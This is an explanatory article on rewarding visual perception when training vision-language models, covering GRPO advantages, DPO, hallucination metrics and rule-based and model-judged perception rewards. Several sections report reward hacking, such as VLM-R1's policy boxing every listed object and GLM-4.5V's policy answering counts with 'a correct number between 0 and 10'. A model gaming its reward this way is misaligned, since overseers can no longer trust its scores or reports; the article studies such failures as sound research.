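# Reward signals for visual perception in training vision-language models

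## What a reward for correct seeing has to measure

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to read charts, photographs, screenshots and scanned documents. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and each update makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. The score usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a model can earn the full reward without reading the image correctly. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of rewarding perception, which means identifying what is in the image (objects, attributes, positions, numbers, text), as distinct from reasoning about it.

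Current models also fail easy questions mainly because of perception errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 short prompts, 316 with an image, and collected six answers per prompt from each model. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the 5,552 wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%).

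The 73% figure has limitations. A language model assigned the causes after reading one failed response for each pairing of prompt and model. A second model put the share at 72%, but humans only spot-checked the labels. The team also kept a prompt only if some model on a test panel had failed it, so the exam is weak evidence of how often perception fails in everyday use. The pool also mixes strong and weak models. Two small models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, produced about a third of the wrong answers, while the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

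Another result of the exam matters more for training. Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and measured how often a model gets all four right on four tries each. When they cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this rate fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic prompts but by only 3.1 on vision prompts. Longer reasoning corrects calculation errors far more often than misread images. Misread images need another remedy, and training is an obvious candidate.

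Some errors also recur in every run. On the harder *HumanSightBench* (2026), before an update added GPT-6 Astra to the comparison, all eight models got the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) wrong in all three runs. Among the counting items, the share was 61.8%.

### From picture to words

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe a VLM as three connected parts. A vision encoder converts the image into vectors, lists of numbers that typically represent patches of the image. An alignment network, often called a projector, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, basing each token on the image vectors, the question and everything written so far. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately,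 then align them on captioned images, then tune the result on questions about images. They often keep some parts frozen in the later steps.

The language model has already learned which things usually appear together, and it can rely on that knowledge instead of the image. This shows up in hallucinations, which are statements about the image that the image does not support. In the 2023 VLMs that Li and colleagues examined, roughly half of the objects a model hallucinated were among the ten most common objects in the dataset. Some questions can also be answered from their wording. *NaturalBench* (2024) cites a test question about whether the image contains a black giraffe, which anyone who knows what giraffes look like can answer "no" without seeing the image. Answering from the wording or from general knowledge is called a language shortcut.

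Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in 2019 and 60 in 2020, and the question is how much sales rose. The right answer is 20. A model that reads the 2020 bar as 50 and answers 10 has made a perception error, because its subtraction is correct. A model that reads both bars correctly but answers 30 has made a reasoning error. Someone who checks only the answer cannot tell whether perception or reasoning went wrong, or at which step.

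The border between perception and reasoning is partly a convention. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about scenes, sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models. It counts an error as perceptual only if it concerns a property explicitly present in the picture, such as size, geometry or the direction someone faces. These errors make up 53% of the failures. Another 41% fall under "latent inference", which is roughly inferring what a picture implies but doesn't show, and 5% fall under abstract reasoning. A labeller who classed some of those inferences as perception would report a much higher share of perception errors, so percentages from different benchmarks can't be compared without knowing how each one defines the term.

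### What an answer-only reward reinforces

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model under training is the policy, and one complete response sampled from it is a rollout. A reward that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward. Many recent methods for VLMs feed their rewards into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics in text. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one prompt, scores each of them, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

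advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen earlier copy of itself. Here is a group of five for the chart question, with readings invented for illustration:

| Rollout | 2019 bar read as | 2020 bar read as | Answer | Score | Advantage |
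|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1 | +0.82 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1 | +0.82 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 20 | 1 | +0.82 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 | −1.22 |
| E | 40 | 60 | 30 | 0 | −1.22 |

The mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.49, so a right answer gets 0.4/0.49, or about +0.82, and a wrong one −0.6/0.49, or about −1.22. (The exact values depend on the group size and on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes; dividing by four instead of five inside the standard deviation gives +0.73 and −1.10.)

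Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. In rollout C, the model read both bars ten units too high, but the errors cancelled, so the update makes the same misreading more likely on similar charts. In rollout E, the model read both bars correctly but subtracted incorrectly, so the update makes the correct reading less likely along with the subtraction error.

An outcome reward carries some information about perception. Correct readings usually lead to right answers more often than misreadings do, so over many groups the update should favour them. How strongly it favours them depends on the gap between the two rates. If a correct reading leads to a right answer 90% of the time and a misreading does so 10% of the time, their average scores differ by 0.8, which is plenty to learn from. The gap is smaller for multiple-choice questions and questions with obvious answers, because a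 misreading can more easily lead to a right answer. If the wording of the question nearly gives the answer away, so that even a misreading leads to a right answer 80% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.1 and chance can hide it for a long time.

Two features of the formula make things worse. First, when all five rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A policy that answers a question correctly 97% of the time will get all five right in about 86% of groups, and in those groups the outcome reward provides no training signal, however sloppy the readings were. Second, the formula divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages when nearly all answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. With scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the single right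 answer gets an advantage of +2.0. If the policy can barely read the picture, that answer may well be a lucky guess, yet it is reinforced most strongly.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any checker that ignores the intermediate steps cannot tell a faithful derivation from a guess with an invented justification. How much this hurts perception in practice has to be tested, but Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Reward, Different Skills* that training with gray canvases in place of the images still produced much of the usual benchmark gain.

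One solution is to score the individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step and credits each token with the normalised rewards of its own step and the later ones. This version outperformed the answer-only one on the paper's mathematics tests. For a VLM, the natural step to score is the reading, such as the box the model draws around an object, the value it reports from a chart, or the description it writes before it starts to reason. A reward for this step is a perception reward, and it would distinguish rollout C from rollouts A and B, provided that the bars' true values, 40 and 60, are available during training.

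### Training on preference pairs

Other methods skip the group of scored rollouts and work from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked better than the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss, which for a single pair reads:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

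For a VLM, x is the image together with the question, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other one. π gives the probability of a response under the policy, and π₀ gives its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. In the derivation, β·log(π/π₀) is the reward of a response, and the rewards of the two responses determine how likely a judge would be to prefer y⁺. Minimising L maximises the probability of the recorded preference.

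The update makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, both relative to the starting point. At first the policy and reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, with β at 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.63. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order get the largest weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

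The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the other response's probability falls faster. The loss also acts on whole responses, much as GRPO applies one advantage to a whole rollout. If y⁺ is "a dog on a lawn" and y⁻ is "a dog with a frisbee on a lawn", and the picture has no frisbee, the pair isolates a perception error. If y⁺ is also shorter or more cautious in tone, the policy may learn brevity or caution instead. The result therefore depends on how the pairs were produced and who labeled them. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but the formula doesn't require them.

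### Three measures and their gaps

Researchers need a measure separate from the reward to find out whether the reward improved perception. Studies commonly use three kinds, and each has gaps that a trained model can end up exploiting.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, a measure of invented objects in captions. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. In the paper's example, a caption describes a woman on a cell phone sitting on a bench, but the photograph has no bench. One of the three objects is invented, so CHAIR-I is 0.33, and the caption counts fully towards CHAIR-S. The ground truth comes from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and a synonym list maps words such as "player" to one of 80 object types.

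CHAIR does not detect anything outside those 80 types, or wrong colours, counts and positions. *THRONE* (2024) points out that CHAIR-S also scores a caption with one invented object the same as a caption with five. The main problem for training is that CHAIR does not penalise omissions, so a model can improve its score by saying less. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt from asking for a "short caption" to asking for a "brief description", LLaVA's captions grew by about 40% and its CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A drop in CHAIR is meaningful only if the captions kept their length and content, so some studies, including *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), also report recall, the share of real objects that the caption mentions.

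The same instability led Li and colleagues to propose POPE, a test made of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The common version uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). The adversarial questions are the most useful here because a model that relies on association will say there is a fork beside the plate when there isn't one. The even split between yes and no answers also reveals a bias toward yes. LLaVA said yes to 95% of the random questions and scored 54% accuracy. POPE's main metric, the F1 score, penalizes this bias less, since a model that always says yes gets an F1 of 67% but an accuracy of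 only 50%.

POPE covers only whether an object exists, so *H-POPE* (2024) extends the questions to attributes. POPE's labels are a more basic problem. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 images. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. InternVL2.5-26B, which had the best average F1 score of 17 models on the original labels, fell to tenth on the corrected ones. Label errors matter more as models improve, because a smaller share of the models' apparent mistakes are real. *SpecLook* (2026), which tests a system that decides when a VLM needs a closer look at an image, lists 234 single-view answers that are wrong under POPE's labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these are right, 41 are dropped as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong. A reward built on labels of this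 quality would penalize some correct readings, and a difference of a point or so on POPE between two training methods is weak evidence that either is better.

The remaining measure uses pairs of images that differ in one relevant fact while the question stays the same. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Ye and colleagues give an example with eight labelled points on a grid, where the question is for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In one image that point, K8, lies at (−1, −1); in its twin it lies at (6, −1). The right answer changes from −1 to 6. With C equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the score over N pairs is

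pair accuracy = (1/N) · Σ C(first image) · C(second image)

A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer will answer both twin images the same way, so it gets at least one wrong and scores zero. Random guessing on yes/no questions still scores 25%. *NaturalBench* applies the idea to ordinary photographs and groups two images with two questions. A model must answer all four combinations correctly, which lowers the score for random guessing to about 6%.

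Paired accuracy is the best of the three at catching language shortcuts, but it checks only the answers. For example, the earlier chart could be paired with a copy in which the 2020 bar reaches 70, so that the correct answers are 20 and 30. A model that reads every bar ten units too high would still get both right. Paired accuracy therefore shows that the answer depended on the image, but not that the model read the image correctly. It also requires matched images, which are easy to generate for plotted points but laborious to find among photographs.

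### What to ask of a perception reward

Methods for rewarding perception differ in what they score, who or what judges, and what outside information they use. All three matter. In an older captioning result, the reward scored the wrong thing even though the judge was consistent and the human data were good. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning models with versions of themselves trained by reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a fixed formula that scores how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. The TopDown model's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but its share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. That share also rose for two of the other four models, stayed level for one and fell slightly for one. The researchers think the likely reason is that CIDEr penalizes invented objects too lightly.

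A reward can score the final answer, a bounding box, a full description, a single sentence or the probabilities the policy assigns to its own words. The more directly it scores what the model read from the image, the less it rewards lucky guesses, although a model can describe an image accurately and then not use that description in its answer.

The judge may be an external verifier, meaning anything outside the policy that checks its output: a rule with labels, another model, a tool or a person. The policy may also judge itself, in which case the reward is self-judged. Wang and colleagues argue that every kind of judge has gaps. Rules cover only what they can check, and a judging model passes on its own blind spots. Training can turn any such gap into reward hacking, where the reward rises without better performance at what it was meant to measure. When a policy judges itself, whatever made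 it read a 6 as an 8 may also make it confirm the 8. An external model avoids this problem only where its errors differ from the policy's, and the *HumanSightBench* items that all eight models got wrong suggest that errors often coincide, above all in counting. Checking a claim may be easier than producing one, so models' errors could coincide less when they judge than when they answer.

Outside information can be labels, a stronger model's output, or a frozen encoder, here a network trained beforehand on images and captions that rates how well a sentence fits a picture. There may also be none, leaving the policy with only unlabelled images and its own output. The term "self-rewarding" is easy to misread because it specifies only the judge, not the information used. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a self-rewarding method that works "without relying on external visual supervision".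 This is accurate in that nobody labels the model's descriptions of the images, but the reward still depends on labelled answers. A description earns a reward of 1 only when the policy, working from that description without the image, reaches the labelled right answer, and the training set supplies about 47,000 questions with such answers.

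## Visual-RFT and VLM-R1: checking boxes and labels by rule

When images already have human labels, a perception reward doesn't need a judging model. A short program compares the policy's box or category name with the label. This is the most external kind of perception reward, because anyone with the labels can recompute the score.

For boxes, the usual comparison is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

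IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose an annotator drew a box around a dog from (100, 100) to (300, 200), in pixels. Its area is 200 × 100 = 20,000. The policy's box runs from (150, 100) to (350, 200), so it is the right size but 50 pixels too far right. The overlap is 150 × 100 = 15,000, the union is 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000, and the IoU is 15,000 / 25,000 = 0.6. If the box is also 25 pixels too low, the overlap falls to 11,250, the union rises to 28,750, and the IoU drops to 0.39. Many tests accept a box with an IoU above 0.5, so they would accept the first box and reject the second. A box that doesn't overlap the annotator's at all scores 0 however close it is, although a variant called generalized IoU distinguishes near misses from distant ones.

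### The reward in Visual-RFT

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, extend a method they first presented in 2025 as Visual-RFT. For detection, the prompt asks for every object of one category, with a box and a confidence for each. A program sorts the boxes by confidence, matches them with the labelled boxes, and gives an IoU of zero to any box that has no match or whose IoU falls below 0.5. The reward is a sum:

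reward = R_IoU + R_conf + R_format

R_IoU is the average IoU of all the boxes the policy reported. R_conf is an average over the same boxes, where a matched box with confidence c contributes c and an unmatched one contributes 1 − c. R_format rewards the policy for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required tags.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs. The policy reports one with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, the other with 0.6 and 0.7, and a cushion it mistakes for a third dog, with a confidence of 0.4. R_IoU is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.47 and R_conf is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3 = 0.73, for a total of 1.20 before the format reward. Without the cushion the total would be 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50, so the rule discourages reporting objects that aren't there. But if the policy also leaves out the second dog, the total rises to 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70. Both averages cover only the reported boxes,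 so a missed object carries no penalty, and the policy earns more reward by dropping any box that would lower the sum of the two averages.

The confidence term pushes the reported confidence c toward 0 or 1. If a box has probability p of being a match, the term's expected value is pc + (1 − p)(1 − c). This is linear in c, so it is highest at c = 1 when p is above one half and at c = 0 when p is below. A policy whose boxes are right 60% of the time therefore maximizes the term by reporting complete certainty, which makes the trained confidences unreliable as probabilities.

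The classification reward is simpler. The policy names, say, the species of a flower and gets 1 if the name matches the label and 0 if not, plus the format reward. Although this is formally an outcome reward, it measures perception fairly well, because the answer directly reports what the model perceives in the image and lucky guesses are rare with about a hundred species to choose from.

### How much it helps compared with imitation

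*Visual-RFT++* mainly adds tool use to the older method, with rewards for searching the web and for writing code that crops or repairs an image. The perception tests compare the rule-based reward with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the labelled answers. Detection is scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of the average precision for each category. Average precision is computed by going through a category's predicted boxes in order of confidence and combining the share of boxes that are correct with the share of labelled objects found.

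| Test | Qwen2-VL size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained classification, one example per class (accuracy) | 2B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| COCO, 8 categories, 8 images each (mAP) | 2B | 19.6 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| LVIS, 6 rare categories (mAP) | 2B | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
| LVIS, 6 rare categories (mAP) | 7B | 15.4 | 27.6 | 33.8 |
| COCO, 17 categories absent from training (mAP) | 2B | 9.6 | 16.7 | 27.9 |
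| COCO, 17 categories absent from training (mAP) | 7B | 25.0 | 26.9 | 32.3 |

Visual-RFT improves on the model before training by 24.3 points in one-shot classification and by 21.0 points on COCO with four images per category. The abstract describes these as gains over supervised fine-tuning, but the gains over supervised fine-tuning are 28.6 and 15.4 points, respectively.

The advantage is large but shrinks with model size. On the unseen COCO categories, it drops from 11.2 points for the 2B model to 5.4 for the 7B model, and on three of the six rare LVIS categories, the 7B model did better with supervised fine-tuning. These perception tests use a 2024 model family and very few labelled images. They are good evidence that the reward makes better use of scarce labels, but much weaker evidence about what it would add to a current model with plenty of labels.

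Results from larger training sets suggest that the advantage of rule-based rewards over supervised fine-tuning depends heavily on the task. In *Perception-R1*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained on 5,000 to 10,000 examples per task. (Xiao and colleagues use the same title for a different paper, in which another model checks the policy's descriptions.) When the task was to find one described object, the rule-based reward beat supervised fine-tuning by only about a point, 89.1% to 88.2%. In counting, it scored 78.1, compared with 58.0 for supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues think the reward helps most in scenes with many objects and categories, where the policy has more possible answers to explore.

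Liu and colleagues also varied the IoU threshold and the weights of the reward terms on the eight COCO categories. The default threshold of 0.5 gave 47.4 mAP, compared with 45.1 at 0.3 and 43.6 at 0.7. Halving the weight of the IoU term lowered mAP by 3.4 points, a larger drop than from halving the weight of either other term. The differences are modest, and only the tool-use rewards were tested with several random seeds, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

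### VLM-R1: listing objects that aren't there

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two tasks with boxes as output. In one, the model reads a description of an object and draws one box around it, and the reward is the IoU plus a format reward. Accuracy on RefCOCO, a standard test of this task, rose from 88.7% to 90.6%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 88.7%.

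In the other task, detection, each prompt listed several descriptions, and the policy had to box every matching object. The team added one to three descriptions from other training examples so that the policy would learn not to box objects that aren't in the picture. They tried mAP as the reward, computed with the official COCO evaluation code.

That code skips any category that has no labelled object in the images it is scoring. This matters little over a whole test set, because every category appears somewhere and false boxes then lower the score. In training, however, the code scored one image at a time. If the prompt asked for a dog, a frisbee and an umbrella, and the picture had no umbrella, a box labelled "umbrella" did not lower the score. Reporting an umbrella therefore raised the expected score if there was even a slight chance that one was present.

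The policy learned to report everything on the list. With a similar reward, average precision at an IoU of 0.5, its answers grew much longer during training. It repeated both correct and incorrect boxes and still earned a fairly high reward. Average precision is also lenient, since wrong boxes ranked below the last correct one don't lower it.

Shen and colleagues stopped this by multiplying the reward by a length factor:

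reward = min(1, labelled boxes / predicted boxes) × mAP

A response with ten boxes for two labelled objects now earns a reward of at most a fifth of its mAP. The table compares the results on a subset of COCO and on OVDEval, a harder detection test that also covers attributes, positions and relationships.

| Reward used in training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 25.5 |
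| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
| mAP × length factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 31.0 |

Training on plain mAP lowered the model's mAP over the full set of categories. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since the labels, the metric and the evaluation code were all standard. With the length factor, the model began working out which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

With the repair, the 32B model's precision rose by 16.8 points, but its recall, the share of labelled objects found, rose by only 1.1. Shen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the penalty on surplus boxes, which makes the model more conservative in predicting boxes. The model also did poorly when trained on COCO's short category names instead of full-sentence descriptions, reaching only 12.6 mAP, again below its starting point.

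### What a missed or extra box costs

Labels record where objects are, but designers must decide how much a missed object or an extra box should lower the reward, and they have done so in very different ways. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) averages the IoU over valid matches only, then gives a reward of 1 if the average exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. *VisionReasoner* (2025) pairs predicted and labelled boxes one to one, and each pair with an IoU above 0.5 adds one divided by the larger of the two box counts to the reward.

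Suppose the labels contain a dog and a frisbee, and every box that matches does so perfectly. The stray boxes are for an umbrella and a bicycle that aren't there. Leaving aside format, confidence and other extra terms, the rules give these rewards:

| Rule | Dog and frisbee | Dog only | Dog, frisbee and two stray boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: average IoU of reported boxes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
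| Deng and colleagues: average IoU of valid matches, then pass or fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues: mAP | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues: mAP × length factor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *VisionReasoner*: matches / larger count | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last two rules score the full, correct answer strictly higher than both other answers. Still, a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit a flaw in a reward formula, because GRPO can reinforce only answers that the policy already samples occasionally. A policy trained on prompts that ask for a single object may rarely produce a long list of boxes. Prompts that name several absent objects make such lists much more likely.

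Yu and colleagues measured how much the number of predicted boxes matters. With a reward for format and IoU alone, their detection model reached 18.8 mAP on COCO. Adding a reward for the right category raised this to 20.2. The largest gain, to 27.6, came from a reward based on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and so penalizes both surplus and missing boxes. A further penalty for missed objects added half a point.

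Partial credit can reopen the gap. *EviRover* (2026) trains a model to mark the differences between two images and accepts matches with an IoU as low as 0.1, so that rough answers also produce a learning signal. If every match counted fully, the policy could scatter large, vague boxes and collect matches by luck. The reward therefore weights each match by the square of its IoU:

soft F1 = 2S / (n + m)

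Here S is the sum of the squared IoUs, and n and m are the numbers of predicted and labelled boxes. Adding a box with IoU q raises the score only if q² exceeds half the current score. At a score of 0.8, that requires an IoU above 0.63, so a poorly placed box lowers the reward. At a score of 0.1, an IoU of 0.23 is enough, which lets a weak policy learn from roughly placed boxes.

Adding more terms to a reward can make training unstable. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) reports early experiments with a six-part reward that had 15 adjustable parameters. The parts partly cancelled each other out, and training was unstable. Training was stable with a simpler reward modelled on VLM-R1, which added a small format reward to the IoU of the final box. That task involved a single box, so the reward didn't have to account for the number of boxes.

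### Rules in released models

Developers of released models use the same kind of rule for part of their training. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), the technical report on two open models, lists a reward for each domain. The reward for locating objects is the number of boxes whose IoU exceeds a threshold, divided by the total number of boxes. The formula does not specify whether the total counts predicted or labelled boxes. If it counts predicted boxes, the model would not be penalized for missing objects. If it counts labelled boxes, the model would not be penalized for predicting extra ones.

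For reading text, the same report uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn the model's answer into the correct one:

reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

This character-level score suits long passages, where one wrong letter matters little, but it works poorly for numbers. A model that reads 1860 as 1880 gets one of four characters wrong and still receives a reward of 0.75.

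The reward flaws described in the report involve other checkers. In pilot runs of more than 500 training steps, the policy learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some judging models accepted it. A rule that compares numbers would have rejected that answer. The report also describes a run in which a weak checker for questions about several images let the policy inflate its reward. After step 150, the damage spread to science and mathematics, even though those domains had a carefully tuned checker.

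*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also includes locating objects among the tasks that rules or executed code can verify, but gives no formula. A later training stage adds counter-intuitive counting tasks and hard-to-read clocks to correct false expectations from earlier training, directly using checkable labels to counter language shortcuts. The report also describes a flaw in training with image tools, where models scored the final answer and the reasoning. The policy drifted towards making a single tool call whatever the task required, so the team added a reward for matching an estimated number of calls.

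Neither report isolates what the box reward contributed. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a report on a successor to GLM-4.5V, comes closer by comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning on more than 30 kinds of task. Scores rose by 4.8% for locating described objects and 3.2% for pointing, but the model was trained on all the tasks together, so the gains can't be credited to any one reward.

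### What the rule leaves unchecked

Such a rule covers only what someone has labelled, and it treats the labels as complete. If annotators overlooked a third dog, the policy loses reward for finding it. Shen and colleagues chose their detection data partly because its annotations were complete, which isn't true of most photographs. Labels are also expensive, so developers generate some of them with models. The data that taught Qwen3-VL to locate objects before reinforcement learning included boxes from an earlier Qwen model and a separate detector, filtered for quality. A rule that checks against such boxes can reward the policy for matching those models' errors.

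Coverage also matters because, as *GLM-5V-Turbo* reports, abilities left out of reinforcement learning sometimes declined, especially those least related to the trained tasks. The tasks chosen for training are those a program can check. For example, the GLM-4.5V team considered video captions too open-ended to verify strictly and preferred questions about when an event happens.

The rule doesn't check free text. If a model draws a perfect box around a dog and writes that the dog is chasing a boy, the IoU is the same whether or not there is a boy. For the reasoning that precedes a box, the rule checks only the format. That reasoning evidently doesn't always help the model place the box. Liu and colleagues credit it with much of their improvement, but Yu and colleagues found that their models did better without it, with an accuracy on RefCOCO of 89.1% without written reasoning and 75.1% with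 it.

Box training might still improve descriptions indirectly, by improving the model's perception of the image, but the evidence is weak. After training on counting, Yu and colleagues' model gained 11.7 points on LLaVA-Bench, a test with open-ended answers, and 3.3 on MMVet, but stayed level on MMBench and lost slightly on MMStar. Rewarding a model for true descriptions requires checking the descriptions themselves, which a simple comparison of coordinates cannot do.

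## Perception-R1 and Perceval: checking descriptions with another model

Sentences are harder to compare by rule than bounding boxes because they can report the same reading in different words, as in "the second bar reaches 60" and "sales hit 60 in 2020." Researchers therefore use a second model as the external verifier to reward true descriptions. The designs differ in whether that model receives the image, and in whether its judgment changes the score of the whole response or only of the false claim.

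### A list of facts and a judge without the image

In *Perception-R1*, which shares its title with the box-scoring work of Yu and colleagues, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) collect visual facts about the training problems before training starts. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro solve the 2,101 training problems of Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, and kept the solutions with right answers. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, then extracted the facts each solution had taken from the diagram, as short statements such as "GE = 10". This left 1,442 problems, each with a list of visual facts.

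During training, Qwen2.5-32B also acts as the judge. It gets the list and the policy's rollout, but not the image, and returns 1 or 0 for each fact:

perception reward = facts found in the rollout / facts on the list

total reward = 0.1 · format + 0.9 · answer + 0.7 · perception + repetition term

The repetition term lowers the reward when a response repeats phrases. Xiao and colleagues added it because the perception reward alone made responses more repetitive, which hurt the model's reasoning.

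For the bar chart from earlier, the list would hold two facts, 40 for 2019 and 60 for 2020. Rollouts A and B state both facts and answer correctly, so with the right format and no repetition they earn 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.7. Rollout C misreads both bars but answers correctly, and earns 1.0. Rollout D misreads one bar and answers wrongly, and earns 0.45. Rollout E reads both bars correctly but subtracts wrongly, and earns 0.8. The mean is 1.13, so C is now below average. Its advantage drops from +0.82 to −0.26, and the update makes its misreading less likely. E is still below average, but its advantage rises from −1.22 to −0.66.

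The perception reward also works when all the answers in a group are right, when an answer-only reward provides no signal. If the format and repetition terms are also equal across such a group, the perception reward's weight of 0.7 has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. This probably explains why the weight hardly mattered. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed between 52.5 and 53.0 for any weight from 0.1 to 0.9.

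The reward measures coverage, which is only part of accuracy. The judge is instructed to focus on whether each fact is present, "not on its correctness or relevance". A rollout that includes both bar heights still gets the full perception reward if it also describes a third bar that doesn't exist, or if it gives two different heights for the same bar, as long as one is on the list and the judge accepts it. A comparable rule for boxes would count the labelled objects found and ignore extra boxes.

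### What fifty problems can show

To motivate their method, Xiao and colleagues tested ordinary answer-only training. They trained two models on Geometry3K with GRPO and sampled 50 geometry problems from the benchmark MathVista. Trained annotators then checked each model's written reasoning for misreadings that mattered to the solution. With training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers rose from 30 to 38, but the number of problems it perceived correctly rose only from 22 to 24.

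They then applied McNemar's test, which uses only the problems whose verdict changed. Perception went from wrong to right on four problems and from right to wrong on two. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 69% of the time (p = 0.69). For the older Qwen2-VL-7B, the split was five to one, with p = 0.22. Xiao and colleagues conclude that answer-only training did not significantly change perception.

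That is correct, but the test had little chance of detecting a change. With six changed verdicts, only a six-to-none split would give a p-value below 0.05. A rough 95% interval for the change in Qwen2.5-VL's perception runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 14, so the data are compatible with a substantial improvement. The observed change was also an improvement for both models.

After training with the perception reward, the split against the untrained model on the same 50 problems was ten to two (p = 0.04), which puts correct perception at 30 of 50. The more relevant comparison is between the two trained models, 30 against 24. Only one of them differed significantly from the untrained model, but that does not establish that the two trained models differ from each other.

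The 50 problems give much better support to another claim, that rollouts like C are common in this kind of data. After answer-only training, 15 of the 38 right answers came with a misreading that the annotators considered essential to the solution. An answer-only reward reinforces such rollouts.

A larger test suggests that answer-only training improves perception a little. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 39,000 questions and sorted its errors on WeMath, a benchmark of 1,740 mathematics problems with images. Perception errors fell by 7.6%, far less than reasoning errors did. The exact figure deserves some caution because GPT-5.1 sorted the errors and the paper argues for its own perception reward.

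### How much the perception reward contributes

The main results compare several ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 1,442 problems. The last column averages four mathematics benchmarks and four general ones.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 47.4 | 37.0 | 47.4 |
| Answer reward only | 73.3 | 51.3 | 38.2 | 50.6 |
| Answer reward and repetition term | 73.6 | 53.0 | 40.1 | 51.7 |
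| Answer and perception rewards, no repetition term | 73.6 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 51.6 |
| All three | 74.2 | 54.3 | 42.4 | 53.0 |

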